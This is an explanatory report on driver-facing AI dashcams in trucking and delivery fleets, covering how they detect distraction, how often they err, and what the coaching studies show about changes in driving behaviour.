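# Driver-Facing AI Cameras: Road Safety and Worker Surveillance

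## What is a driver-facing AI camera, and why do fleets install it?

A driver-facing camera is a small video camera in the cab of a truck, van or bus that points at the driver. It often shares a housing with a second lens that films the road ahead, and the combined unit is called a dual-facing camera. An AI camera uses software called a driver monitoring system, which infers from the images whether the driver is holding a phone, looking away from the road, nodding off or driving without a seat belt. Most systems also use telematics, the data on speed, braking and location that the vehicle sends to the employer.

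The case for the cameras starts with the danger of driving for a living. Camden, Glenn and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-based Driver Monitoring Systems*, cite US labour statistics that put the rate of fatal injuries among truck and delivery drivers at 26.8 per 100,000 full-time workers, 7.7 times the rate for all workers. They also cite research that traces most collisions to something a driver did or failed to do. A road-facing camera records the collision but often misses the driver's part in it.

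### What fleets do with the pictures

Fleets use the pictures to warn the driver, to coach the driver and to settle arguments after a crash.

When the software detects a phone in the driver's hand or eyes that stay shut, a speaker in the cab warns the driver with a beep or a spoken message, and the driver can put the phone down or pull over. In principle, nobody outside the cab has to know about the alert. Samsara, a large supplier, sells a version that monitors eye movement and yawning for signs of drowsiness, according to Transport Topics' *How AI Is Unlocking New Value From Onboard Cameras*.

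In coaching, a supervisor goes over clips or scores with the driver. Alliance Industries, an Ohio manufacturing group that has cameras from the supplier Motive on some of its vehicles, told Transport Topics that one driver had more than 200 alerts for following too closely. After managers talked to the driver, there was only one more incident. This example supports coaching with cameras, but it is weaker support for the driver-facing lens, because the road-facing lens captures following distance. Boyle Transportation, a trucking firm in the same article, coaches its drivers with a road-facing camera and cameras on each side of the truck. Camden and colleagues argue that many of the gains in driver behaviour still depend on the driver-facing lens, which is hard to dispute for distraction and drowsiness.

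The footage matters most as evidence when a car driver and a truck driver give conflicting accounts. Brad Klepper, a lawyer whose firm defends truckers, gives the standard example in *It's about safety, not a peep show* (2026). A car cuts in front of a truck and brakes hard. The road-facing lens records the car, and the driver-facing lens records whether the trucker's hands were on the wheel and eyes on the road. If they were, the footage exonerates the trucker, but Klepper adds that the same evidence can hurt the trucker just as easily.

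### From hard braking to the driver's face

Gary Rayner and Tom Lafleur founded DriveCam, now called Lytx, in 1998, according to UC San Diego Library's *Lytx, Inc*. By Lytx's own chronology, it introduced its first crash recorder in 1999 and a model with views of both the cab and the road in 2001. Driver-facing cameras are therefore about as old as the industry, but what triggers them has changed.

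Early systems used an accelerometer to detect a hard brake or sudden swerve, then saved the seconds of video before and after it. The camera filmed continuously and discarded nearly everything else. According to the mapping company HERE (2017), the recorder sent a 12- or 20-second clip to a review centre, where people scored it, and the fleet received it the next day with coaching notes. Software did not interpret the video. IPVM's *Drivecam Video Monitoring Examined* cautioned that DriveCam's term "video analytics" simply meant using clips to see what had happened.

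That arrangement had an obvious flaw. A driver who texts for ten seconds on a straight, empty road causes no jolt, so the camera saves no clip.

Swift Transportation, one of the largest American trucking companies, brought this older kind of camera to national attention. In May 2015 it began fitting Lytx units with both lenses to the 6,000-odd trucks it owned directly, of more than 18,000 it operated. *There's pressure in the industry to monitor truck drivers* (Morris, 2015) reported that Swift would not watch live, that the system would keep only the ten seconds on either side of an unusual event, and that Lytx would look at each clip before Swift did. Swift's president, Richard Stocking, told drivers in an internal video that "we are not watching the driver; we are watching out for the driver." Many drivers did not believe it. Long-haul truckers sleep and eat in their cabs, and one compared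 the plan to putting cameras in the homes of Swift's executives.

When investors bought Lytx for $500 million the next year, Fortune (2016) wrote that the business faced two threats, a backlash from drivers that might push the cameras out of favour and self-driving trucks that would make them pointless. Ten years later, neither has stopped the cameras from spreading.

Lytx also released its first recorder with machine vision in 2015, and its competitors built their products around the same idea. According to Camden and colleagues, older systems relied on the accelerometer to flag a possible event and on a person to confirm it, while many newer ones run image-recognition software on both lenses as the vehicle moves. These systems can respond to the driver's face and hands even when the truck's motion doesn't change. Klepper lists looking down at a phone, yawning, head nodding and driving unbuckled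 among the behaviors some cameras detect, and Transport Topics adds smoking, eating, reading papers and fiddling with the dashboard. The software makes mistakes, so carriers typically have a person check a clip before anyone acts on it.

Faster detection made in-cab alerts possible, because a clip that arrives the next day is too late to wake a drowsy driver. It also let cameras record far more of the working day as events. Suppliers are now automating the step after detection. In June 2026 Netradyne added AI agents that respond to the camera data, saying it wanted to build "systems that actively drive what should happen next" (Lockridge, 2026, *Netradyne Intelligence Uses New AI agents to Automate Response*). In November the telematics firm Geotab announced fatigue detection, two-way audio, a measure of how well coaching works, and location-based privacy controls (Automotive Fleet, 2026,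 *Geotab Adds AI-Powered Driver Coaching and Fatigue Detection Features*).

### Event-based and continuous recording

Event-based recording saves only a short clip around a trigger. Continuous recording saves everything for a set period, whether or not anything happened.

Drivers and legal experts both prefer event-based cameras. The American Transportation Research Institute (ATRI), the research arm of the main US trucking lobby, surveyed 2,100 drivers along with legal experts and insurers. Based on that work, *Industry Use and Perspectives on Driver-Facing Cameras* (Leslie, 2024) reports that drivers' approval was 22% higher for event-based cameras and that 88% of the legal experts favoured them. The legal experts prefer them because a crash victim's lawyers can obtain the footage before trial, and a long archive gives those lawyers more old lapses to show a jury. However, according to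 Heavy Duty Trucking, 77% of the legal experts had known an event-based camera to miss critical driver behaviour at least once.

Current products do not fit either label. Motive's camera saves clips when a trigger occurs, but Motive's *AI Dashcam* also offers customers footage from the last 30 to 235 hours, up to an hour per request. Samsara's *World-Class AI Dash Cams* lists on-demand retrieval and optional live streaming for "virtual ride-alongs". Camden and colleagues call it a misconception among drivers that the cameras record all the time, and Klepper mocks the fear that somebody is watching a live feed. Both may be right about how most fleets use the cameras, but they are too reassuring about what the equipment allows. A driver has to ask what the software analyses, how long the device stores footage and who can retrieve it, because the answers can all differ.

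The supplier's own staff may also see the clips. A Motive vice president told Transport Topics that a team of more than 400 people reviews and labels every video its cameras capture to train the company's models.

### Suppliers and numbers

Market research firm Berg Insight estimates that almost 7.6 million video telematics systems were active in North America in 2025 and just over two million in Europe, according to Computer Weekly's *North America drives video telematics market to 22 million units by 2030*. In 2020 the North American figure was 2.1 million, and Berg Insight expected it to reach about 4.4 million by 2025, according to Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *The Video Telematics Market*. The 2025 estimate was about 70% above that forecast.

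These figures cover every kind of fleet camera, including units that film only the road, so fewer vehicles have a camera on the driver. Berg Insight's totals don't show how many fewer, but a trade survey gives a rough idea of how common driver-facing cameras are. *Dual-Facing Dashcams Gain Traction in 2025 Safety Survey* (Lockridge, 2025) reports that 35% of responding fleets had dual-facing cameras, after three years at 25% or below, and that more fleets planned to add them within a year than any other safety technology. The survey drew 129 responses from the magazines' own readers and counts fleets rather than vehicles, so multiplying 35% by 7.6 million would not give a reliable estimate of vehicles with driver-facing cameras.

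Lytx, the largest specialist in fleet video, was the first supplier to pass one million video subscriptions. Samsara has the most cameras deployed of any company selling general fleet-management software. Motive, which began in 2013 as KeepTruckin, and Netradyne, a video safety specialist, each have roughly half a million units or more. The Chinese-founded hardware maker Streamax is less well known to drivers, but it has equipped over five million commercial vehicles worldwide, and its devices often run other firms' software. The business now extends beyond trucking. Trucking and logistics bring in about 30% of Motive's recurring revenue, and FreightWaves' *Motive files for IPO, signaling next phase of fleet-tech arms race* reports faster growth in construction, field service and passenger transit.

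### Why fleets pay for it

Crashes are expensive. Morris cites a 2012 estimate by the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), the US regulator of commercial trucks and buses, that the average injury crash cost $195,258 and the average fatal crash over $3.5 million. Federal rules required carriers to have $750,000 of insurance per incident. Settlements routinely exceeded that, and the largest of 2014 was over $34 million.

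Much of that money changes hands in disputes about fault, which carriers believe they are likely to win. Camden and colleagues cite research that finds the car driver predominantly at fault in 71% to 91% of fatal crashes involving commercial vehicles, and add that injured people often sue the carrier regardless. Legal and insurance experts surveyed by ATRI estimated that driver-facing footage exonerates the driver in 52% of insurance claims and 49% of lawsuits, according to Transport Topics' *Inward-Facing Cameras Rate Low With Drivers*. Those shares are lower than the fault figures would suggest, though they are based on the experts' impressions rather than a count of cases.

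A carrier can still benefit from the other half because, as Klepper points out, a company that sees damning video early can settle quickly and avoid a trial. The carrier therefore has an interest in having the footage whatever it shows, while the driver's interest depends on the content.

Lawsuits also put pressure on fleets without cameras. Trucking Dive reported that ATRI advises these fleets to prepare a "thorough justification" for going without, so that they can defend the choice in court. Leslie suggests citing documented safety procedures that make the cameras redundant, the cost of storing footage, or the difficulty of recruiting safe drivers. This advice from the industry's own researchers shows that cameras have come close to being the default.

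Lower insurance premiums are a weaker reason to install the cameras than sales literature suggests. In a survey by the supplier Teletrac Navman, 65% of fleets reported lower premiums after installing safety technology, according to Recycling Today. But Sentry Insurance gives only "a nominal discount" to trucking customers who share data from Motive's systems, and its head of transportation pricing told Transport Topics that the company could not yet reliably connect particular driving behaviours to the likelihood of an accident. The industry was still gathering its own evidence in June 2026, when ATRI (2026) asked carriers to join a before-and-after study of driver-facing cameras.

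Fleets also have a regulatory reason to install some kind of camera. FMCSA keeps a safety record on every carrier, and crashes count against it. Through the agency's *Crash Preventability Determination Program*, a carrier can submit the police report and other evidence and ask for a ruling that a crash was not preventable. If the agency agrees, it leaves the crash out of the carrier's Crash Indicator score and notes the ruling in the records that employers check before hiring a driver, though the crash stays visible on its website. Since 1 December 2024, the programme has accepted 21 types of crash. Twenty are specific situations, such as a car hitting the truck from behind, and the last is any other crash where video shows the sequence of events.

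FMCSA's *Crash Type Eligibility Guide* (2024) requires video to be a dated, time-stamped recording of the moments before, during and after the crash that matches the police report. The recording can come from a dashcam, a traffic camera or a nearby shop's security system, and the guide does not require a view of the driver. This requirement gives fleets a reason to film the road but no particular reason to film the cab, although suppliers' customers often hear simply that "cameras" help with the regulator.

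### Safety tool or surveillance

The same camera can prevent a crash and cost a driver a bonus, so the hardware alone doesn't determine whether a system is for safety or surveillance. This report distinguishes the two by where the data go. A system serves safety to the extent that its data go only where they prevent crashes, and it becomes surveillance when the employer keeps, watches or reuses those data to control the worker. Most real systems do some of each.

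Uses of the camera range from an in-cab alert that leaves no record to a scorecard, a rating built from recorded events, that determines who gets the better routes. Coaching falls in between, closer to one end or the other depending on what else the supervisor may do with the clip. ATRI's *Driver-Facing Camera Data Collection Form* (2026) has carriers tick every approach they use, with the boxes for coaching and discipline side by side.

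Employers can monitor drivers even when the camera system stores no footage. Motive sells a privacy mode that stores no driver-facing video, images or sound. According to Motive's *Driver Privacy Mode (AI On)*, the employer still receives event logs, scores and coaching tasks for distraction, seat belts and phone use. The mode protects drivers who change clothes in the cab, but it does little for those who worry about their scores.

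Crash evidence doesn't fit as neatly into either safety or control. A clip that helps win a lawsuit saves money, and perhaps a driver's licence, without preventing a crash or controlling anyone. But the camera has to record the clip first, and a manager can then use it for something else.

Employers make the serious argument that discipline also prevents crashes. Dismissing a driver who texts at the wheel every day arguably protects other road users more than any number of in-cab alerts would, and the legal experts in ATRI's survey regarded punitive use as necessary even though drivers disliked it. If they are right, some of what drivers experience as control should count as safety. Whether they are right depends partly on whether sending alerts to managers prevents crashes that the in-cab alerts alone would not.

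## How does the camera decide that a driver is distracted, and how often is it wrong?

The software uses an image of the driver to estimate where the head and eyes are pointing and what the hands are holding, then checks whether the behaviour lasts. It can make a mistake at any of these steps. If the behaviour lasts, the device may sound an alert, upload a clip or do both. A person or a second program may check the clip before the event counts against the driver's score.

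### Reading the face and hands

There is a bargaining dispute over whether to call a lens that only feeds software a "camera" or a "sensor", but the software needs a clear image either way. Samsara warns customers that sunglasses, hats, masks, a hand over the face and a very dark or very bright cab can all cause false alerts. It suggests encouraging drivers to take their sunglasses off, though they may need them when driving into a low sun.

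*Comprehensive Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Tools for Driver Monitoring* (Yang, Ridgeway and colleagues, 2024) reviews the research behind these estimates. Older gaze software worked in stages. One system found the face, placed 56 landmark points on it, and used their positions to work out which of six regions the driver was looking at in each frame, such as the road or the rear-view mirror. It was right 91.4% of the time on images of 50 people. From about 2015, neural networks trained on labelled images became the usual method, and one was 95% accurate using only the upper half of the face.

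Those figures come from small tests. The 95% result comes from 11 drivers, and other studies in the review used one, three or four. When one team tested 13 people wearing various glasses, by day, at night and in harsh light, accuracy was about 80%, even with software that digitally removed the glasses. That team also put closed eyes and glances at the lap in a single category. Both look like lowered eyelids from a camera near the mirror, although one driver may be asleep and the other checking a switch.

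To detect drowsiness, researchers often measure the share of time in which the eyelids cover at least 80% of the pupils. Commercial systems also use cruder signs. According to Motive's help page *Safety Events*, two yawns within two minutes count as drowsiness, and so does one yawn after a five-second look down, so a bored driver could easily be flagged as drowsy.

To detect a phone, the software looks for an object in the hand. In a small, dim picture, a wallet or a hand cupped against the ear can resemble a phone, and a phone held low in the lap may barely be visible. Suppliers also have to decide what to flag. Motive flags cigarettes, food and handheld phones, but not vapes, drinks or phones in holders.

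Mirror checks are harder to classify because good drivers move their eyes and heads all the time. Software that treats a head turn as inattention will flag some of these drivers for checking their mirrors, as Amazon delivery drivers have complained. Motive's definition of distraction covers only looking down, so it should exclude mirror checks, but it also excludes staring out of the side window for five seconds.

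### How long is too long?

Drivers normally glance at things like the radio, so the software acts only when a behaviour lasts. Motive's default for both phone use and looking down is five seconds at 25 mph or above. Samsara also starts at 25 mph, but by default it uploads an event only after nine seconds of inattention, which a fleet can change to seven or thirteen. At 65 mph a truck covers about 480 feet in five seconds and 860 feet in nine.

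A shorter wait would catch more dangerous glances, but also more harmless ones. *Understanding In Cab Detections*, a help page from another supplier, RoadEazy, says the low sensitivity setting produces fewer detections and fewer false positives, while the high setting also picks up subtle behaviours.

Waiting also filters out some of the software's mistakes, though probably not the worst ones. If the software misread 2% of seconds at random, it would almost never misread five in a row. The errors that remain tend to have a constant cause, such as a driver's sunglasses or the angle of the camera, so they affect the same drivers repeatedly.

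### The beep, the clip and the score

The in-cab alert and the manager's record are separate settings. Motive lets a fleet record an event without alerting the driver and, for some behaviours, alert the driver without creating an event. Samsara leaves in-cab audio alerts for distraction off by default, but an event over the threshold still uploads a clip and affects the driver's safety score. A Samsara fleet that turns detection on and changes nothing else therefore records the distraction without sounding an alert that might have interrupted it.

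Samsara's clip runs from 2.5 seconds before the alert to 2.5 seconds after it. Those five seconds may show a driver looking down without showing why, though a manager can request a full minute of video.

An optional Samsara feature called Nudges gives drivers a chance to correct themselves first. The device repeats its alert, and Samsara reports the behaviour to the manager only after a set number of alerts, typically two in 12 hours. Samsara then also uploads the earlier events from that period, unless the fleet changes another setting. Requiring two alerts protects a driver from a one-off error, but does much less for a driver whose glasses cause the same error every day.

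Event counts can be misleading. Samsara uploads at most three phone events an hour for each driver, so a driver who is on the phone for the whole hour can look much like one who picked it up three times. An event can also go on the wrong driver's record. Motive's drivers cannot dismiss an event even if somebody else was driving, so a fleet administrator has to reassign or dismiss it.

### The Virginia Tech benchmark

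*AI Dash Cam Performance Benchmark Testing* (Camden, Soccolich and colleagues, 2023), a Virginia Tech Transportation Institute study, compared units from Motive, Samsara and Lytx mounted side by side in one truck on a closed track. Motive paid for the study and chose the behaviours to be tested. Virginia Tech last revised the report in October 2025, but the tests date from spring 2023 and the products have changed since.

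A single driver performed six behaviours, each 15 times by day, 15 times at night and nine times at twilight, for a total of 39 runs per behaviour and 234 per system. The researchers rotated the units through three positions on the windshield, all within the makers' installation rules. They counted a run as a success if the unit gave the correct in-cab alert.

| Behaviour | Motive | Samsara | Lytx |
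|---|---|---|---|
| Phone call | 95% | 38% | 28% |
| Texting, phone held up | 92% | 47% | 18% |
| Texting, phone in lap | 53% | 15% | 8% |
| Following too closely | 67% | 18% | 28% |
| Rolling through a stop sign | 77% | 0% | Not tested |
| No seat belt | 100% | 0% (alert not properly enabled) | 100% |

Lap texting was the hardest of the three phone tasks for every system to detect. The driver looked down for only 2.5 seconds at a time, less than the looking-down thresholds that Motive and Samsara now publish, so a system generally had to recognize the phone. Detection was also worse in the dark. Lytx's unit caught 73% of phone calls by day and none at night or twilight, and Motive's detection of lap texting fell from 67% by day to 40% at night. The unit's position also affected the texting results.

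Several rows are a weak basis for comparing the companies. Virginia Tech learned only after the study that Samsara's seat-belt alert had not been working. Samsara's zero for rolling stops also looks suspicious, because its published trigger was 10 mph and the truck rolled through at 15. A faulty setting could explain that better than poor computer vision, although the report does not identify one. Lytx had switched off its stop-sign alert for every customer because it produced too many false alerts. The report also prints identical alert times for phone calls and texting with the phone held up, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

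Thresholds have also changed. The test driver stayed about one second behind the car ahead, which was close enough to meet the trigger Motive published in 2023. Motive's default is now a 0.7-second gap held for 15 seconds, so the same driving would no longer trigger it.

The test driver was a white man with glasses, who wore a white shirt to make the dark seat belt stand out. Camden and colleagues tested only in dry weather, and they acknowledge that the results may differ for other drivers and clothing.

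The study's biggest gap is false alerts, which the researchers said they did not assess in depth. Fleet Maintenance's *All AI dashcams the true winner in technology comparison study* (2023) reports that they saw none during the runs but acknowledged that measuring them would take a different kind of study. A track test with scripted misbehaviour gives a system few chances to mistake ordinary driving for something else. Jim Brady, a Lytx vice president, objected that a device can capture more events by being "significantly noisier". He claimed that Lytx's customers see precision of 95% or better, meaning that at least 95% of its alerts are correct.

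Fleet Maintenance's *Nauto edges AI dash cam competitors in VTTI benchmark study* (2025) reports that Virginia Tech ran a similar test in 2024 on a camera from Nauto, another supplier. The camera gave in-cab alerts for distraction 100% of the time, after 3.8 seconds on average. That is much better than most of the 2023 results, but like them, it doesn't measure how often the camera mistakenly detects a phone.

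Motive used the 2023 results in its advertising, and Samsara took Motive to arbitration. FreightWaves' *Samsara awarded $30M over Motive’s marketing claims; Motive beats patent infringement case* (2026) reports that Samsara accused Motive of testing units with safety features disabled. In February 2026 the arbitrator awarded Samsara $30.3 million on a group of claims that included false advertising. Motive's website now carries a notice that its statements about having a camera three to four times more successful, accurate and speedy than Samsara's were "literally false".

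Motive's chief executive, Shoaib Makani, told staff that the company had stopped using the studies, according to FleetOwner's *Both Motive and Samsara share wins and losses in ongoing legal battle*. He added that customers choose Motive after months of trials in their own vehicles. Those trials are a better test than the track if the fleet counts false alerts as well as correct ones. The arbitrator's decision is sealed, so outsiders cannot tell which flaws mattered most. The percentages are safer to read as a record of how three particular units performed in 2023 than as a ranking of their makers.

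The study also surveyed 188 licensed truck drivers, who rated the products' video, images, alert sounds and hardware design under code names. Motive did best on night video, which 64% of respondents rated good, compared with 46% for Lytx and 31% for Samsara. Drivers liked Samsara's seat-belt alert best. They wanted small units and loud, short, polite alerts. One wrote, "If I heard 'put down phone' I'd listen." About 43% of those who rated the daytime video already used Motive, and the questions covered presentation, so the survey can't show how accurate the cameras are.

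### Why most alerts can be wrong

The benchmark measured how often a system catches real phone use. A driver facing discipline needs to know what share of phone-use alerts are correct, and that share can be much lower.

In this example with invented figures, the software checks 1,000 moments of driving, and the driver is using a phone in 10 of them. It catches 95% of the phone use and wrongly flags 2% of the other moments.

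- True alerts: 95% of 10 = 9.5
- False alerts: 2% of 990 = 19.8
- Share of alerts that are right: 9.5 ÷ 29.3 = about 32%

A 2% error rate sounds small, but the software applies it to 99 innocent moments for every guilty one. If *p* is the share of moments with real phone use, *s* the share of those that the system catches and *f* the share of innocent moments that it flags, then:

share of alerts that are right = *ps* ÷ (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

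The result depends heavily on *p*. If drivers use a phone in 100 of every 1,000 moments, 84% of the camera's alerts will be right. If coaching then cuts actual phone use to 5 in 1,000, only 19% will be right. A fleet's alerts become less reliable as its drivers improve, even though the camera hasn't changed.

To reach the 95% precision that Lytx claims, the system in the example could flag only about one innocent moment in 2,000. This is possible, because a longer threshold and a reviewer's check can remove many false alerts. But a fleet would need to know whether a supplier's figure applies to the raw alerts in the cab or to the events left after review.

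If the camera only beeps, it is tolerable for one in three alerts to be correct. The driver gets a prompt for nine or ten real lapses and is briefly irritated by each of the 20 false alerts. That irritation does add up, and a Lytx spokesperson told Fleet Maintenance that drivers who hear too many false alerts may start to ignore all alerts.

A warning letter is different because it accuses someone and stays on file. If a manager sent one for every alert in the example, about 20 of the 29 letters would describe something that never happened. If a reviewer checked the clips first, threw out 90% of the false alerts and kept every true one, two false alerts would remain alongside the 9.5 true ones, and roughly one letter in six would still be wrong. Because the errors cluster, the same driver may get several mistaken letters, and a manager may take the repetition as proof.

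### When software also handles the response

In June 2026, Netradyne released AI agents that automate more of what follows an alert. Lockridge reports that the platform starts and carries out the follow-up itself. The new agents include one that sends drivers recognition for good driving and another that produces performance figures, dashboards and written summaries for executives. Netradyne's chief executive, Avneesh Agrawal, presented the product as a way to act promptly on what the cameras find across a whole fleet.

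A mistaken compliment does little harm, but a mistake in a summary for executives carries more risk because they don't see the clips behind it. If the summary shows phone use rising at one depot, the cause might be the drivers or a batch of badly angled cameras.

The amount of human review depends on the supplier and on the fleet's settings. Motive validates fatigue events before they appear on the dashboard and lets an administrator dismiss any invalid event, but it also offers automatic coaching for some events. With Nudges, Samsara uses automated logic to screen out false positives before an event affects a score, but that logic may have the same weaknesses as the system that made the mistake.

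Carriers can keep their usual human check of each clip when they add agents. In the example, a reviewer would need to watch 29 clips to find the nine or ten genuine ones. At Samsara's five seconds per clip, that is less than two and a half minutes of video. Carriers may still be tempted to drop the check, since automation is sold partly as a way to save staff time.

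## Do the cameras change how people drive?

Drivers take fewer recorded risks when a supervisor reviews the clips with them. There is much less evidence that in-cab alerts alone have this effect. Most of the controlled research predates software that can recognise a phone and used recorders triggered by a jolt. Nearly all of these studies count risky-driving events, meaning behaviours or manoeuvres that someone judged unsafe, and a drop in those events does not by itself show a drop in crashes.

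### Two trucking companies

Jeffrey Hickman and Richard Hanowski of the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute ran an early trial funded by FMCSA. FMCSA's *Evaluating the Safety Benefits of a Low-Cost Driving Behavior Management System* (2010) gives the full results.

Researchers put DriveCam recorders in 50 trucks at each of two carriers. Carrier A hauled dry goods over long distances, and Carrier B delivered drinks and paper goods locally. A jolt of about half the force of gravity made the recorder save 12 seconds of video from both lenses. For the first four weeks, the recorder's warning light stayed off and managers could not see the clips. For the next 13 weeks, the light flashed whenever the recorder saved a clip, and managers could watch the clips and coach the drivers.

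Events at Carrier A fell 38% (the report also gives 37%), from 1.9 to 1.2 per 10,000 miles. At Carrier B they fell 52%, from 4.0 to 1.9.

The study had no control group, so a change in season, freight or routes could explain part of the fall. Only 77 of the 100 drivers stayed in the analysis. DriveCam, the only supplier to answer the researchers' call for proposals, provided the equipment for free, recruited the two fleets and scored the clips.

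The statistical evidence is also weaker than the percentages suggest. Hickman, Hanowski and Ajayi report effect sizes of 0.31 and 0.28 in *Evaluation of an Onboard Safety Monitoring Device in Commercial Vehicle Operations*. An effect size divides the average change by how much drivers vary, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 moderate. The published p-values of 0.046 and 0.03 match a one-sided test, which looks only for a fall. On the two-sided test the researchers used to plan their sample, the p-values would be roughly 0.09 and 0.07, both above the usual 0.05 cut-off.

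Dividing the published event counts by the miles driven shows which behaviours changed.

| Events per 10,000 miles | Carrier A, before | Carrier A, during | Carrier B, before | Carrier B, during |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All events | 2.0 | 1.2 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| Driver not wearing a seat belt | 0.7 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Following too closely | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

At Carrier B, only the increase in seat belt use kept the overall result positive, because the other behaviors, taken together, got worse. Wearing a belt can save a driver's life in a collision but does not prevent one. Following too closely did not improve at Carrier A, and its rate more than doubled at Carrier B, although the baseline there included only five events.

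Even the seat-belt result at Carrier B is doubtful, because drivers there covered the driver-facing lens, which hides whether they are wearing a seat belt. The recorders saved two clips with a blocked lens during the baseline and 276 during the coaching phase, more than the 117 valid events in that phase.

Carrier B's managers also did very little of the coaching. Of 14 drivers who returned a questionnaire after a coaching session, one had watched the video. Most feedback was a general message to every driver, such as a reminder of the seat-belt policy. Hickman and Hanowski suggest that this general feedback and the knowledge of being monitored were enough to change drivers' behaviour. That may be true, but the blocked lenses could also explain much of the result.

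Carrier A followed the coaching protocol much more closely, and FMCSA's report presents the carrier's results as evidence for the power of video. The 13 drivers who reviewed a clip with a manager cut their event rate by 42%, which was statistically significant. The other 23 cut theirs by 34%, which was not. Both groups improved by about 0.7 events per 10,000 miles, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of coaching. The coached drivers' severe events fell by 76%, but that was not significant either. Managers had picked those drivers because of their severe events, and drivers picked after a bad period tend to improve even without coaching.

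### Lights against coaching

Hickman and Hanowski turned on the warning light and the coaching together, so they could not separate the two effects. FMCSA's later field test also paired flashing lights with coaching (*Performance Assessment of an Onboard Monitoring System for CMV Drivers*, 2016).

The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) did separate them. *Evaluation of an in-vehicle monitoring system (IVMS) to reduce risky driving behaviors* (Bell, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) followed 315 vehicles at 20 sites from April 2012 to July 2014. Some were pickups that technicians drove to oil and gas wells, and the rest were box trucks delivering to convenience stores. All had a recorder with both lenses.

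The researchers divided the sites into three groups. After a baseline period, one group got warning lights alone and then lights with coaching, another got them in reverse order, and the control group got neither. In a final period, all three returned to baseline conditions. Every site also displayed a weekly chart of its drivers' combined progress, so even the control group had some feedback.

The light stayed green during smooth driving and flashed yellow or red after a harsh manoeuvre. It made no sound, and supervisors got no summary of the warnings. In the coaching period, supervisors were supposed to meet privately each week with any driver who had a serious clip and review the video. Supervisors coached 88% of these drivers at least once.

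#### How the researchers measured risk

Drivers with an event recorder learn to brake and turn more gently. This is an improvement in itself, but it also means the recorder saves fewer clips of whatever else they are doing, so a driver who brakes softly while texting can appear to have stopped texting. When necessary, the supplier normally adjusted the trigger so that the recorder kept saving clips. This works for coaching, but it makes one month's clip count hard to compare with the next.

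Bell and colleagues added a separate recording trigger for the research and did not change it during the study. It was more sensitive than the commercial setting, so fairly ordinary braking could set it off. They then randomly selected one clip per vehicle per day and measured the share that showed serious risk. Drivers could no longer keep phone use off camera by braking a little more softly, although texting on a smooth, empty road could still go unrecorded.

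The supplier's staff coded the clips for about 60 behaviours and scored each clip's severity from 0 to 4. NIOSH counted scores of 3 and 4 as serious. NIOSH researchers did not code the videos themselves because they wanted to protect drivers' privacy, so the main outcome depends on the judgement of the company that sold the system. The coding rules stayed the same throughout, but the paper does not describe hiding each clip's group from the coders. The coders discarded 16% of the clips because something blocked the view.

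#### What the odds ratios mean

Before any individual feedback, 628 of the two intervention groups' clips showed serious risk and 5,353 did not. Dividing the first number by the second gives odds of 0.117. With coaching and lights, 1,024 clips showed serious risk and 16,035 did not, so the odds fell to 0.064, which is 0.54 times the earlier figure.

The control group's odds also fell, from 0.144 to 0.109, or 0.76 times the baseline. Dividing 0.54 by 0.76 gives an odds ratio of 0.72. A ratio of 1 would mean that the odds fell by the same proportion in both groups, and a ratio below 1 means that they fell further with coaching.

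Bell and colleagues published a ratio of 0.52. Their model treats each group and period separately and allows for repeated clips from the same vehicle, so its ratio need not match the one from the pooled counts, but the gap between them is still large. Coaching clearly did better, though "halved the odds" is a generous description.

| Comparison | Serious risky driving | No seat belt |
|---|---|---|
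| Coaching and lights against control | 0.52 (0.33–0.82) | 0.18 (0.08–0.41) |
| Lights alone against control | 0.86 (0.51–1.43) | 0.66 (0.30–1.45) |
| Coaching and lights against lights alone | 0.61 (0.43–0.86) | 0.27 (0.15–0.48) |
| After feedback ended, against control | 0.27 (0.12–0.60) | 0.57 (0.16–2.00) |

The brackets show the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fits the data. For lights alone, the range runs from nearly halving the odds to making driving worse. NIOSH's *In-vehicle Monitoring Systems*, a guide for employers, makes the stronger claim that lights alone brought no decline in risky driving. In the published counts, the lights-only group's share of serious clips did fall, from 10.5% to 7.5%, but the control group improved by about as much.

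The study also judged the lights partly on behaviour they could not detect, such as handheld phone use. The lights reacted to harsh manoeuvres, so a driver could text under a green light. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that the lights might have done better if the study had counted only manoeuvres.

The design has other weaknesses. The oil and gas company's 13 sites were randomly assigned to groups, but the trucking company's seven were not. The researchers don't know what supervisors said in the coaching sessions, or what rewards or penalties drivers expected.

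### After the coaching stops

The improvement lasted after the feedback ended. In the final period, 4.8% of the intervention groups' clips showed serious risk, compared with 10.6% of the control group's. The intervention groups' rate during coaching had been 6.0%. NIOSH puts the follow-up at about three months.

The coached drivers' seat-belt advantage over the control group was no longer statistically significant, apparently mostly because the control group improved. In the pooled counts, the share of clips showing an unbelted driver stayed close to 15% among drivers who had received coaching but fell from 40% to 25% in the control group.

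A later Virginia Tech study, described in Heavy Duty Trucking's *Effectiveness of In-Cab Coaching for Trucking Fleets* (2022), followed seven fleets, with 354 drivers and 116 vehicles, over 3.8 million miles. Researchers recorded normal driving for one month, gave feedback and coaching for nine months, and then, as in the earlier study, withdrew the system for two.

During the coaching period, the rate of high-severity events fell by 64% in Fleet A and 37% in Fleet H. In the two months after coaching was withdrawn, the reductions were 73% and 69%, presumably measured from the original baseline. Coaching worked better when it came within a week of an event and less well when it was sporadic.

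The article gives no percentages for the other five fleets. It reports that performance and safety improved "in most cases", which suggests that at least one fleet did not improve. The large reductions at two fleets are a poor guide to the average across all seven. The article also mentions no control group. About 95% of the recorded events were low-severity, so the headline percentages are based on a small share of the data.

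The effect may have lasted because drivers formed better habits or because they assumed someone was still watching. In the NIOSH study, the recorders kept running during the final period. The Virginia Tech researchers also kept counting events, so some recording equipment must have stayed in the vehicles. Neither study shows how drivers behave once they know the camera has been removed.

### Coaching without a camera

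If drivers improve mainly because a supervisor pays attention to them, coaching should also help without video. Claims Journal's *Study Shows Monitoring Plus Coaching Can Cut Risky Driving in Half* (2020) describes a small test of this by Virginia Tech. A supplier put plug-in telematics devices, with no cameras, in 23 pickups that oil-field workers drove in Colorado and Utah. The drivers did not know about the devices, so the monitoring could not have influenced the researchers' baseline.

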